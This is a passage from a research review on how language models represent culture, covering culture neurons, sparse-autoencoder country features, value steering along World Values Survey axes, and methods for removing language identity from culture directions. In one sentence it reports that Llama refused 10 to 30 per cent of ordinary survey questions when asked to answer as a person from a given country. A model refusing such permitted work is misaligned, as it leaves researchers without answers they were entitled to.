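The survey items illustrate the difficulty. Namazifard and Galke turned each possible answer to a question into a separate statement. If the German and Persian corpora both contain "family is important" and "family is unimportant", they express the same values and differ only in language.

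They also report that no neuron belonged to the pure sets of all six cultures, and conclude that cultural representations are highly specific. The scoring method almost guarantees this result, because a neuron that is equally active in all six cultures gets the highest possible entropy and so can't be among the lowest 1 per cent. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) do report both culture-general and culture-specific neurons.

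Yamamoto and colleagues also measured benchmark scores, which are more informative than perplexity. Suppressing their culture neurons lowered scores on cultural benchmarks by up to 30 per cent but hardly changed scores on general benchmarks of language understanding. If the benchmarks are in the same language, damage to the model's ability in that language should have lowered both.

Testing whether the MUREL neurons encode culture or language requires text about one culture written in the language of another. Switching off a true Danish culture neuron should make English text about Denmark harder to predict, and switching off a Danish-language neuron should do the same for Danish text about China. Namazifard and Galke tested neither combination.

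### Sparse features and country prototypes

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which limits how cleanly any selection of neurons can separate two properties. A sparse autoencoder tries to get around this by rewriting an activation x in terms of a much longer list of features, of which only a few are usually active:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

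The list z contains the strength of each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x while most entries of z are zero. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, which is a vector in activation space, so a sparse feature is also a direction. This direction comes from training on large amounts of general text instead of a contrast chosen by a researcher, but someone still has to decide which features count as cultural.

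Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, made that decision with country labels. They began with short statements about customs, food and daily life in 22 countries. About half came from CANDLE, an existing collection extracted from text mentioning each country. GPT-4.1 wrote the rest, with instructions to leave out the names of countries, nationalities and cities. After checks, there were 4,334 statements.

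For each statement, they recorded each feature's highest value on any token. They computed the mutual information between the feature and the country label, which is how much knowing the feature's value reduces uncertainty about the country. If half the statements are labeled Japan and half are labeled United States, a feature active on every Japan statement and no US statement removes all the uncertainty, which is 1 bit. A feature active on half the Japan statements and no US statements provides about 0.31 bits, and a feature equally active on both provides none.

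Khanuja and colleagues kept the highest-ranking features. A country's prototype is the average of these features over its statements, and the steering vector comes from subtracting the average prototype of the other 21 countries:

δ = p(target) − average of p(others)

v = W_dec δ

The second line converts the difference between features back into a vector in the residual stream. They added this vector at every layer where they used an autoencoder.

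All the published statements and writing prompts are in English, so this is a same-language contrast. Its baseline is better defined than in a stated-country contrast because it consists of known countries. But the baseline isn't neutral, because seven of the 22 countries are mainly English-speaking (the list includes the United Kingdom as well as England and Scotland). These make up a third of the baseline for Turkey, so the Turkish vector may still partly point away from English-speaking countries in general.

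### Names first, customs later

Country names can distort a culture contrast, and every CANDLE statement contains the name of its country or a variant of it. When Khanuja and colleagues selected features for Gemma 2 2B from CANDLE alone, 14.1 per cent came from the model's first layer. When they also included the statements without names, that layer's share fell to 0.17 per cent, because the names had led to the selection of features that detect little more than a word.

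Some of this probably remains, because the CANDLE half of the data still contains the names. Taking each feature's highest value over the statement makes this worse, because one occurrence of "Turkish" is enough to activate a feature for that word.

The selected features in Gemma 2 9B changed with depth. In layers 0 to 15 of 42, they mostly responded to names and nationalities, such as the word "Indian". In layers 33 to 41, many concerned cuisine, institutions or politics. A feature for olives and olive oil was shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and one for tea was active for 18 of the 22 countries. Russia's most distinctive features concerned sanctions and international relations, which suggests that the model learned about Russia largely from news.

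However, the country can be identified long before the late layers. Khanuja and colleagues rewrote statements to remove the names, then trained a simple classifier at each layer to identify the country. Its macro-F1 score, which weights all countries equally, exceeded 30 per cent at every layer and peaked at 53.2 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for guessing. The type of information therefore changes with depth, but cultural information is available throughout.

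The feature descriptions may also be unreliable. They come from Neuronpedia, a website where language models write explanations of features. One early feature associated with Thailand is described as "African countries and geography", and one associated with Australia is described as being about India. The explanations could be wrong in such cases, or the features could have more than one meaning.

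Several features associated with France, Germany, Italy and Spain concern languages or language proficiency. In English text, these features respond to language as a topic, but adding them to a steering vector could still make the model more likely to mention Italian, for example, or even switch to it.

### Steering against naming the country

Khanuja and colleagues tested their vectors on the writing tasks from Veselovsky and colleagues' study, such as a story about a boy and his kite. They compared steering to a prompt that began with "I am from" and the country's name. Two language models judged which text was more faithful to the culture and which contained rarer cultural details. If the judges disagreed, the result counted as a tie.

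In the best setup, with Gemma 2 9B, steering when the prompt named no country won 48 per cent of the comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24 per cent. On rarity, it won 53 per cent and lost 17 per cent. When the prompt already named the country, steering won 55 per cent of the comparisons on faithfulness and 59 per cent on rarity against the same prompt without steering.

These figures are probably biased towards steering. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues chose the smallest steering strength at which the steered texts stayed passably fluent and scored higher on culture than the texts from explicit prompts. They then reported how often steering beat explicit prompting, apparently on the same writing tasks. The explicit prompt had no comparable setting to tune.

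The judges may also reward cultural markers more than accuracy. For a product review with an Indian perspective, the steered model advertised a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" with a sacred touch and the scent of turmeric. An explicitly prompted model reviewed a chai machine. Both reviews got 7 out of 10 for faithfulness, but the steered review got 6 for rarity and the prompted one got 2. An Indian reader might call the steered review a caricature. Khanuja and colleagues warn of this risk, but no readers from the 22 countries rated the texts.

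The results for individual countries are harder to dismiss. With steering alone, steering toward Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost 3, while steering toward Egypt won 5 and lost 11. When the prompt also named the country, steering toward Egypt won 13 and lost 5. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the Egyptian vector contains relevant content but doesn't identify the country by itself. This may be because the distinctive late-layer feature they list for Egypt concerns Islam and its cultural context, and they also list it for Turkey.

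### What the model knows about a country

Khanuja and colleagues infer from the gains that models often have cultural knowledge that ordinary prompts don't bring out. This may hold mainly for well-documented countries, because they included only countries with at least 500 statements in CANDLE. Egypt was the only African country that qualified.

In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to study cultural bias inside models, specifically how Western cultures dominate the representations of others. They found that cultures with few resources were less susceptible to such biases, probably, they think, because the model knows little about them. If so, a low bias score for such a culture would not show that the model represents it well or separately. A neuron or feature search in the same model might also find little for that culture, and a researcher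 could mistake missing knowledge for successful separation.

Selecting features by their association with a country also doesn't establish that the model uses them. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) studied stereotypes about age, disability, gender and similar categories. A classifier detected the stereotypes best in the middle layers, but activations influenced the answer most at the final layer, between 36 and 53 per cent of the model's depth later. Tumurchuluun and colleagues report that *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Zou, Jiao and Hu, 2026) combines feature analysis with ablation and steering to study culture. This combination is better suited to showing which features affect the output, but it separates culture from language only if the tests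 vary the two independently.

### Whether a feature has the same effect in every language

Khanuja and colleagues didn't test their English-derived features on prompts in other languages. The closest evidence comes from the stereotype study, where Tumurchuluun and colleagues removed one feature at a time and measured the change in bias in English, Spanish and Dutch. They counted a feature as language-agnostic if the standard deviation of its effect across the languages was less than half the average size of the effect. This was true of 18 per cent of features with one set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, and of 6 or 7 per cent with each of three other sets.

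Chance could produce the low figures, so they don't show that most features work differently in each language. If a feature's three effects were independent random numbers around zero, it would still pass about 7 to 11 per cent of the time, depending on how one computes the standard deviation. Only the 18 per cent is clearly above that range. In the two sets of autoencoders trained on multilingual text, the average effect of removing a feature was close to zero, so there was little effect to compare between languages.

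The choice of autoencoder also affected the results. Removing features linked to disability shifted the answers towards the stereotype with one set and away from it with another. *Language over Content* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders don't support general conclusions about a model's behaviour because their results depend on the input. It instead uses transcoders, which break down the feed-forward network's computation into features and let researchers trace how one feature affects another.

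### A Korean feature that responds to King Sejong

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched for language-specific features by applying the entropy score to the sparse features of Llama 3.2 1B, using text in 15 languages. They also required a feature to be active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and in at least 98 per cent of the examples in a language, and less than half as often in every other language. Of about two million features, 540 passed, most of them in the middle and late layers.

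This selection should favour language over culture. The texts came from three datasets that contain the same material in different languages, so differences in topic should largely cancel out. A feature active only in passages about Korean history also could not be active in 98 per cent of the Korean examples. Yet two of the Korean features, in layers 10 and 12, had explanations about King Sejong and the invention of Hangul, the Korean alphabet. A Thai feature responded to the word for Thailand, a Portuguese one to Brazil and a Hindi one to Pakistan.

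The explanations describe only the passages where a feature is most active. The Korean features are active in nearly all Korean text, and most strongly in text about King Sejong and his alphabet, so they are not simply detectors for the king. Some other features peaked on even less expected text, such as a Japanese feature that was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. A feature's strongest activations therefore may not show its main role in the model.

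Even so, a feature can meet a strict definition of language-specific and still carry cultural content, so setting it to zero would remove both the language information and the cultural content. The same mixture could distort the subtraction of neuron sets, because removing neurons specific to the Korean language from the Korean culture set would also remove any Korean history they encode.

Nobody has measured how much cultural knowledge such a deletion would remove. Andrylie and colleagues found that suppressing a language's features mainly raised perplexity in that language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, likewise found that removing such features reduced a model's abilities in one language and barely affected the others. But a model that has lost some of its Korean will do worse on every question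 in Korean, cultural or not. Isolating the cultural loss would require comparing Korean questions about Korea with equally difficult Korean questions about arithmetic or France. English questions about King Sejong would show whether the knowledge survives elsewhere in the model.

### How far units and directions agree

The closest agreement concerns Turkey in Gemma 2 9B, which both Khanuja and colleagues and Veselovsky and colleagues studied. The late-layer features that set Turkey apart concern Middle Eastern cuisine and Islam. The Turkish direction from the stated-country prompts made the same model describe a Levantine dance and a Syrian dip. The two groups used different texts and built their vectors differently, so the mixing of Turkey with its wider region probably comes from the model rather than from one method. Yamamoto and colleagues similarly found that neurons specific to one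 culture also supported knowledge of related cultures.

Both lines of work also show that English text alone is enough to find cultural content that changes what a model writes. The evidence from directions is broader because Veselovsky and colleagues used their English-derived vectors on prompts in four other languages. For the features, transfer to other languages is still an assumption.

The neuron and direction results agree mainly in a shared weakness, since a vector built from translations and a neuron set built from corpora in six languages both leave language and culture mixed. The 56.7 per cent figure for pure neurons doesn't measure how much of culture is free of language. The upper-layer culture neurons in Gemma 3 12B don't contradict Han and colleagues' success at layer 28, because a layer can work well for steering without containing the responsive neurons.

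Sparse features make a vector easier to inspect. A researcher can look through the features that make up a Turkish vector and remove those about language proficiency or the word "Turkish" before steering, which is impossible with a plain difference in means. This works less well for Korean, where a single feature represents both the language and the culture, so removing it removes both. Projecting out a language direction could also remove cultural content.

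## Do directions for cultural values behave like directions for cultural facts?

Most of the results so far concern names, cities, foods and local facts, where researchers can count how often steering produces the local answer. On a question of values, such as whether abortion is justifiable, a model can at best come close to the country's average answer, so researchers need a different metric.

### Two axes for a country's values

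Researchers usually measure cultural values with the World Values Survey. Its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey's results into a map with two axes. These axes come from a factor analysis of average answers to ten questions, according to *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025). Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying scores that explain why the answers to many questions rise and fall together.

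The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. In a traditional society, people tend to consider God very important, want children to learn obedience and faith rather than independence, reject abortion, are proud of their nation and favour more respect for authority. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression. Near the survival end, people put economic and physical security first, describe themselves as less happy, reject homosexuality, wouldn't sign a petition and are wary of trusting others.

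The questions about abortion and homosexuality belong to different axes, although both concern whether something is morally justifiable. If a model treats them as nearly the same question, its two axes will be linked even before steering.

### One dilemma, two opposed options

Dang and colleagues steered three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B) along these axes. Their target countries were Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. They used dilemmas because direct survey questions worked badly. Llama refused to answer 10 per cent of the survey questions when told to be a person from a given country, and 30 per cent when given a detailed profile. Qwen stayed at 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale in 40 per cent of its answers.

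Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the dilemmas, and the team selected 600, half for computing the vectors and half for testing. The model under test chooses between options A and B, and its preference is

P = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋))

where z₊ is the model's score for the secular-rational or self-expressive option and z₋ its score for the other one. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give P = 0.73. Dang and colleagues average P over the dilemmas for each survey question and use the human factor analysis to place the model on the map.

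The steering vectors contrast the two options of each dilemma. Both options are in English, so language identity cancels out, but differences in wording remain. For example, one option might mention prayer and the other a day off.

They added each vector at the four layers where it changed P most: layers 16 to 19 of 36 in Qwen, 8, 9, 11 and 12 of 28 in Llama, and 12 to 15 of 34 in Gemma. The strength α ranged from −0.3 to 0.6, and the effect levelled off at about 0.5. The Gemma layers are 35 to 44 per cent of the way through the model, while Han and colleagues' local vector worked best 58 per cent of the way through a larger Gemma 3 model. The vectors came from different kinds of text, so this difference doesn't show that models process values earlier than facts.

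*Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Dang and Masud, 2026) describes the same models, countries, layers and number of scenarios as this study. It is an earlier version of the study, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

### Naming the country does less for values

Naming the country in the prompt brought Gemma 2 9B to nearly 90 per cent local answers on factual questions, but had a much smaller effect on values. The next table shows the distance between each model's position on the map and the country's, averaged over India, Mexico and Vietnam. The profile is a description such as "You are Aarav, a person from India", followed by typical answers to the ten survey questions. The last column combines this profile with steering.

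| Model | No prompt | Country named | Survey profile | Profile and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.54 | 3.42 | 2.25 | 1.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.30 | 2.42 | 2.16 | 1.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.46 | 3.31 | 2.92 | 0.51 |

Naming the country produced a statistically significant improvement in only one of twelve combinations of model and country. Adding the steering vector to the profile produced a significant improvement in eleven, all except Gemma on Denmark.

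But the comparison favours steering, because Dang and colleagues fitted the steering strength to each country's real position, and the prompts had no equivalent setting. The profile also tells the model how people in the country answered. Steering on facts brought out the khorovod without anyone mentioning it, whereas here the information about India comes from the survey. The result therefore shows that researchers can move a model to a chosen point on the map, but it doesn't show that the model already encodes India's position.

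The profiles may also have the happiness scale reversed. They describe a typical Dane as "not very happy" and a typical Mexican as "not at all happy", although people in both countries usually report high happiness. If the same reversal affected the target positions, some of the distances are wrong too.

Steering on values has side effects similar to those of steering on facts. The value vectors alone lowered accuracy on 1,000 Global MMLU questions by 2.4 points in Llama, 2.7 in Qwen and 4.4 in Gemma. The stated-country directions lowered accuracy on MMLU by 2 to 4 points.

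### When one axis moves the other

Ideally, a vector for the traditional–secular axis would leave the survival–self-expression axis alone. Dang and colleagues measure how far this fails with the entanglement ratio:

E = |change along the other axis| / |change along the intended axis|

If steering moves a model by 1.0 along the intended axis and by 0.8 along the other, the ratio E is 0.8. E is 0 when the model moves only along the intended axis, and 1 or more when it moves at least as far along the other.

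Steering without a prompt gave average ratios of 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Adding the profile in a prompt lowered them to 0.53, 0.73 and 0.74. Workplace dilemmas remained highly entangled in all three models, with ratios of 0.80 to 0.89 even with the profile included.

The ratio ignores sign, so a vector that makes a model more secular and less self-expressive can have the same E as one that increases both. It also becomes unstable when the intended change is small. In one test at α = 0.2, the vector for the survival–self-expression axis moved Qwen towards self-expression in workplace dilemmas and towards survival in legal ones. The overall change along the intended axis was only −0.0013.

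The vector in that test is defined to point towards self-expression, yet it moved Llama towards survival in all three kinds of dilemma. The sign may have changed between the definition and the plots. Alternatively, a vector computed from texts that end with one option may act differently on a prompt that lists both.

### A flaw, or a copy of human societies?

The two axes are also correlated across countries in the survey (r = 0.474). Dang and Masud therefore call the entanglement a "critical validation" and argue that the models have absorbed a real dependency. They cite modernisation theory, according to which economic development shifts a society towards secular-rational and self-expression values together. The extended version says more cautiously that the coupling isn't necessarily an artefact, but treats it as a limit on control.

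If countries are about equally spread out on both axes, a correlation of 0.474 means that a country one unit higher on one axis is on average about 0.47 units higher on the other. E should therefore be roughly 0.47 if the models match human societies. Steering alone produced 0.72 to 0.81, so the models seem to link the axes more tightly than human societies do. Only Llama with the profile came close to the human figure. Matching human societies would also mean including exceptions, such as societies that are secular but oriented towards survival, which a single diagonal direction can't reach.

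The best evidence for the "faithful copy" reading comes from work using a different theory of values, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges 20 values in a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence and universalism are compatible, and values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) computed directions for these values in *Steering Geometry*. The 20 values are spaced 18 degrees apart, so the theory predicts the cosine between every pair of directions.

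In the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, the predicted and measured similarities had a rank correlation of 0.46 for difference-in-means directions and 0.51 for the best method. Steering towards one value also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposed ones. These directions therefore reflect some of the structure of human values, but the match is only moderate. The tiny p-values have the same weakness as Said and Shock's, because the 190 pairs of values come from only 20 directions and so aren't independent.

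The correlation for difference-in-means directions also fell to 0.24 after instruction tuning, and Dang and colleagues used instruction-tuned models. Abootorabi and colleagues found that vectors optimised directly for an output steered about as well but had almost none of the circle's structure. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a direction reflects how people's values fit together. Schwartz's circle is also meant to hold in every culture, so finding it in a model is weak evidence of whether the model represents differences between cultures.

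The dilemmas could produce some of the entanglement. Dang and colleagues asked 65 Vietnamese people both the original survey questions and the matching dilemmas. They found a significant relationship on at least one test for four of the five traditional–secular questions, but for only two of the five survival–self-expression questions, homosexuality and trust. The correlation for trust was negative (−0.30), which would mean that people who trusted others more chose the trusting option less often. If most of the survival–self-expression dilemmas measure something else, such as general openness to change, steering on one axis will affect the other.

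Entanglement might also reflect American politics rather than differences between countries. In American debates, opinions on God, abortion, homosexuality and patriotism often go together as liberal or conservative positions. A contrast computed from English text could pick up that pattern even though no option names a country. Comparing the angle between the two vectors across several languages would help test this. If the angle were much larger in Vietnamese than in English, the entanglement would depend on the language and could not be a general representation of human societies.

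The "faithful copy" reading probably explains part of the entanglement, since related values do have related directions. But it is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because the entanglement exceeds the human correlation and one axis is only weakly validated.

### One vector for six moral preferences

A direction specific to one country might avoid the problem of steering two axes separately. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested such country vectors as a baseline for its own method. The test used dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a self-driving car must spare one of two groups. The dilemmas measure six preferences, such as sparing the young over the old or the many over the few. The score is the distance between the model's preferences and those of people in the country, so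 lower is better.

For each country, they took activations for prompts like "Answer as someone from [country]" that included a trait common there, and subtracted activations for prompts like "Answer as someone with the opposite values". They added the result at layer 32 of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, with a strength of 1.5. This reduced the average distance across 20 countries from 0.454 to 0.430, or about 5 per cent. Averaging the model's answers under six personas reduced it to 0.364. Their own method, which combines the answers of four personas built from survey data with a running average for each country, reduced it to 0.346.

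Dao-Sy and colleagues suggest that one fixed direction is poorly suited to changing six preferences. A vector changes all six in fixed proportions, so it may correct a model's preference for sparing the young while making its preference for sparing more people worse. This is the entanglement problem with six axes instead of two. They note that a better search over layers and prompts might help. The vector was also at a disadvantage because it came from values such as religiosity, which may have little to do with whom people would spare in a crash.

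Part of the small improvement from steering may have nothing to do with culture. Dao-Sy and colleagues also made Phi-4's choices less extreme by dividing the difference between its scores for A and B by a constant. Dividing by 3 reduced the distance to 0.420, and dividing by 8 reduced it to 0.381. Both results were better than steering, although dividing by a constant adds no information about any country. Any vector that makes a model less certain could reduce the distance in the same way.

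Their method also depended less than one might expect on which country's survey profile it used. Replacing each country's profile with one from another country chosen at random raised the distance only from 0.356 to 0.357 in Qwen2.5 7B, and from 0.395 to 0.412 in the 14B model. This resembles the results for Turkey on factual questions, where the average of the other countries' directions had much of the same effect as Turkey's own direction.

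### Does the prompt's language shift the answers?

A prompt in Vietnamese could move a model's values towards those of Vietnam even without steering. Testing this requires varying the prompt language and the named country separately, as several recent studies do. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) combines English or Chinese as the prompt language with an American cultural prompt, a Chinese cultural prompt or no cultural prompt, and gives each model a 24-question survey 20 times per combination. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) extends the approach to ten countries, but can't separate language from country for Nigeria because English is both the official language and the language of the study. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) averages the answers for each country over all prompt languages to find what a model attributes to that country regardless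 of the prompt language.

A model's answers can change without becoming more accurate. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' answers with human ratings of everyday behaviour. Prompting in local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios produced additional variation, so the researchers then crossed four societies with four survey languages to test whether this variation was accurate. In a control, they told GPT-5 to predict students' answers, because most human participants were students. Its estimates changed noticeably (the old and new ones correlated at 0.73 across societies for the average scenario), but their accuracy hardly improved.

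Dao-Sy and colleagues tested whether language moves a model towards the right country's preferences. They gave the unsteered models each country's dilemmas in its own language without naming the country, so language was the main cue. They then compared the answers with the preferences of people in randomly assigned other countries, repeating the assignment 1,000 times. If language had this effect, the true pairing should have given a smaller distance than most random ones. It didn't for their own method, where p-values were between about 0.75 and 1.00, and they report the same pattern for the unsteered models.

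This is decent evidence that language alone doesn't give these models a country's moral preferences, but it covers only two Qwen2.5 models and one kind of dilemma. Some of the 20 countries also share a language, so swapping Mexico's preferences with Colombia's is a weak test. *The Masked Advantage* found an advantage for the local language on facts, but this may not extend to values, which are rarer in training data.

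*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also suggests that a model's origin has a limited effect on its values. It tests models with questions from the World Values Survey and a survey of moral judgments, and concludes that American values persist in Chinese models. Some of the prompts are entirely in Chinese.

### Will an English value direction work in Vietnamese?

Dang and colleagues computed and tested their vectors on English dilemmas, with A or B as the answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether those vectors change a model's choices in Vietnamese, Hindi, Spanish or Danish, the obvious languages for the four target countries. The closest experiment is the country-vector baseline, which Dao-Sy and colleagues tested on dilemmas in each country's language. The contrast prompts they print as examples are in English. If all the contrast prompts were in English, the baseline's weak result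 could partly reflect poor transfer between languages. Without a comparison on English dilemmas, we can't separate poor transfer from the other problems with that vector.

Earlier results support opposite predictions. A contrast between obedience and independence isn't tied to a particular country, so it may transfer between languages as well as Schut and colleagues' topic vectors did. But it may also change with the language as much as Said and Shock's contrast between Africa and the West did, since a word like "secular" may have quite different associations in Hindi and Danish.

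A direct test would translate the dilemmas into Vietnamese, compute a second vector from them, and apply both vectors to Vietnamese dilemmas that were not used to compute either one. If the English vector moved the model as far as the Vietnamese one and in the same direction, the value contrast would be largely independent of language. If it moved the model along a different diagonal, the English direction would depend on how English texts associate one value with another, even after English language identity was removed from it.

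## How can language identity be removed from a culture direction?

A researcher who has only Turkish text about Turkey and English text about the United States can still try to remove the language difference from the resulting culture direction. This requires an estimate of that difference and a rule for removing it. Most available methods come from multilingual search and translation, where nobody needed to keep cultural content, so they may remove some culture along with the language.

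### Subtraction and projection

In the two-dimensional example, the local-text contrast is v = (3.6, 0.8), the sum of a language difference of (3, 0) and a culture difference c = (0.6, 0.8). Someone who knew the language difference exactly could subtract it from v to recover c.

Projection needs only the direction of the language difference, not its size. If u is a vector of length 1 along the language axis, the cleaned direction is

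v′ = v − (u · v)u

where u · v is how far v extends along the axis. Here u = (1, 0) and u · v = 3.6, so v′ = (0, 0.8). The language part is gone, but so is the 0.6 of the culture difference that lay along the same axis. The squared length of the culture part falls from 1 to 0.64, a loss of 36 per cent.

Let θ be the angle between the culture difference c and the language axis. The component of c along the axis is |c| cos θ, so projecting out the axis leaves a squared length of |c|²(1 − cos²θ). This removes 1 per cent of the squared length when cos θ is 0.1, 9 per cent when it is 0.3, and 81 per cent when it is 0.9. The cosine between the cleaned direction and the true culture difference is √(1 − cos²θ), which is 0.8 in the example. That is only slightly above the uncleaned contrast's 0.76, but the cosine with the language axis falls from 0.98 to 0.

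A researcher can't observe the 36 per cent directly. The contrast as a whole loses 95 per cent of its squared length because most of it was language. To work out how much of the culture part was removed, the researcher needs a separate estimate of the culture difference, for instance from a same-language contrast, and could steer with that estimate instead.

With more than two languages, the language differences span a subspace. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span it, the projection becomes

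v′ = v − VVᵀv

and the culture part loses |Vᵀc|²/|c|² of its squared length. A culture difference in a random direction would lose r/d on average, where r is the number of language directions and d the number of dimensions. With 10 directions in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.24 per cent. A much larger loss would mean that language and culture really overlap, or that the supposed language subspace contains culture.

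Subtraction avoids this loss but is sensitive to scale. If other texts gave a language difference of (2.5, 0), subtracting it would leave (1.1, 0.8), which still contains 0.5 of language identity. Projection would still give (0, 0.8).

### Subtracting averages

Much of the early work used multilingual BERT (mBERT), a model trained to fill in masked words in Wikipedia text from 104 languages. Researchers wanted to find a sentence's translation by looking for the most similar embedding, a single vector that represents the whole sentence. But embeddings tended to cluster by language, so a search often ranked sentences in the same language above sentences with the same meaning.

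The simplest remedy is to subtract each language's average, a method known as centering. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, averaged the embeddings of Wikipedia sentences in each language l to get m(l), then replaced each embedding h with

h′ = h − m(l)

Centring, which subtracts each language's average from its sentence vectors, raised mBERT's accuracy at finding translations from 77.6 to 83.8 per cent. A linear classifier could still identify the language of a centred sentence 85.3 per cent of the time, down from 96.0 per cent. This is surprisingly high, because a linear classifier fitted to data in which all languages have exactly the same average should learn to ignore the input. Small differences between the subtracted averages and those of the classifier's sentences may explain part of the result. With static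 word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence, language identification fell to chance after centring.

Centering both sides of a culture contrast subtracts m(Turkish) − m(English) from it. The choice of texts to average determines what this removes. The next table compares subtraction with projection for three choices of text, using the invented numbers.

| Text used for the averages | Estimated language difference | After subtraction | After projection |
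|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel text | (3, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| General text containing half the culture difference | (3.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4) | (−0.04, 0.36) |
| Only text about the home country | (3.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the last row, the estimated language difference is the culture contrast itself, so removing it leaves nothing of the culture direction. Wikipedia probably belongs in the middle, since each edition tends to have more about the places where people speak its language. The choice of text can therefore matter more than the choice of method when cleaning a culture direction, though these local topics hardly matter for retrieving translations, and removing them may even help.

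ReCoVeR, the method that Sterz and colleagues used to keep models in the right language, takes its averages from the parallel texts of FLORES, over all tokens except the first. As a formula, the vector for language l in a set of languages L is

r(l) = m(l) − (1/|L|) Σₖ m(k)

To remove language identity from a Turkish–American contrast, one would subtract the difference r(Turkish) − r(English) or project it out. The average over all languages cancels in this difference, so here ReCoVeR is the same as centering with parallel text. Subtracting that average matters only when someone uses one language's vector alone.

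Sterz and colleagues steered a model by scaling r(target) − r(source) to a fixed length and adding it at every layer. When asked a question in one language and told to answer in another, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 93.7 per cent of lines in the requested language with steering, up from 33.1 per cent without it. The vectors evidently capture a large part of language identity.

It is less clear whether these vectors change only the language. Accuracy on translated MMLU questions changed by at most 0.4 points with steering, but in that test the vector was for the same language as the prompt. When questions asked for an answer in another language, the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language rose from 16.6 to 25.4 per cent, much less than the share in the right language. This may be because the questions that Llama answered in the right language without steering were easier. But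 in one published example, the answer changed along with the language. Asked in German to name the star closest to Earth and answer in French, Llama wrote in German that it was Proxima Centauri, while the steered model wrote in French that it was the Sun.

The vectors might also contain regional information. In Qwen 2.5, the vector for Chinese was close to those for Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. Sterz and colleagues say these languages have little in common apart from geography. But the grouping could also come from how the model splits their scripts into tokens.

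When Sterz and colleagues left out one layer of Qwen at a time, control over the output language weakened most without layer 1 or 2, and somewhat less without one of layers 22 to 27. They computed a separate vector for each layer, so anyone removing language identity from a culture direction should use the language vectors from the same layer as that direction.

### Finding a language subspace

Averages describe only where the texts in each language are centred. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead finds the directions in which activations vary most. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variation, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all those before it.

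Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias*, used a method similar to PCA. They took 10,000 sentences in a language, found the main directions of their embeddings and projected out the first few. Removing one direction raised the score of a model whose embeddings clustered by language from 23.3 to 45.2 on a test of matching questions to answers in 11 languages.

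But the same treatment hurt a model trained to match questions and answers across languages. Its score fell from 62.6 to 59.5 with one direction removed and to 56.5 with four. Yang and colleagues conclude that the main directions of such a model also carry meaning. Removing directions may also remove meaning from the middle layers of modern language models, where translations already have fairly similar activations. Because the method analyzes each language separately, it can't distinguish a direction that marks text as Turkish from one along which Turkish texts differ in topic.

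Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, addressed this by analysing all the languages together:

1. Average the embeddings of each language and put the averages side by side as the columns of a matrix M.
2. Separate M into a vector μ that all the languages share and a remainder that differs between them.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find up to r perpendicular directions that account for most of the remainder. These are the columns of V. A further adjustment keeps μ perpendicular to them.
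4. Replace each embedding h with h − VVᵀh, which moves it into the null space, the part of the space with no component along any column of V.

With L languages, r can be at most L − 1, and Xie and colleagues generally used this maximum. Removing the subspace raised mBERT's accuracy at finding translations, averaged over 36 languages, from 37.5 to 44.6 per cent. Centering reached 39.6 per cent, and Yang and colleagues' method reached 41.2 per cent with 15 directions removed. Accuracy barely changed in LaBSE, a model trained on translations. Languages with similar grammar were also similar within the subspace, which supports the view that the subspace mostly represents language.

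For a culture direction, the language subspace should be estimated from parallel text. Xie and colleagues used ordinary web text in each language and count it as an advantage that their method needs no translations, but this is a drawback here. If r = L − 1, the subspace contains every difference between two language averages. Projecting it out would therefore reduce a local-text contrast computed from the same web text to zero, as in the last row of the table, however much culture the contrast contained.

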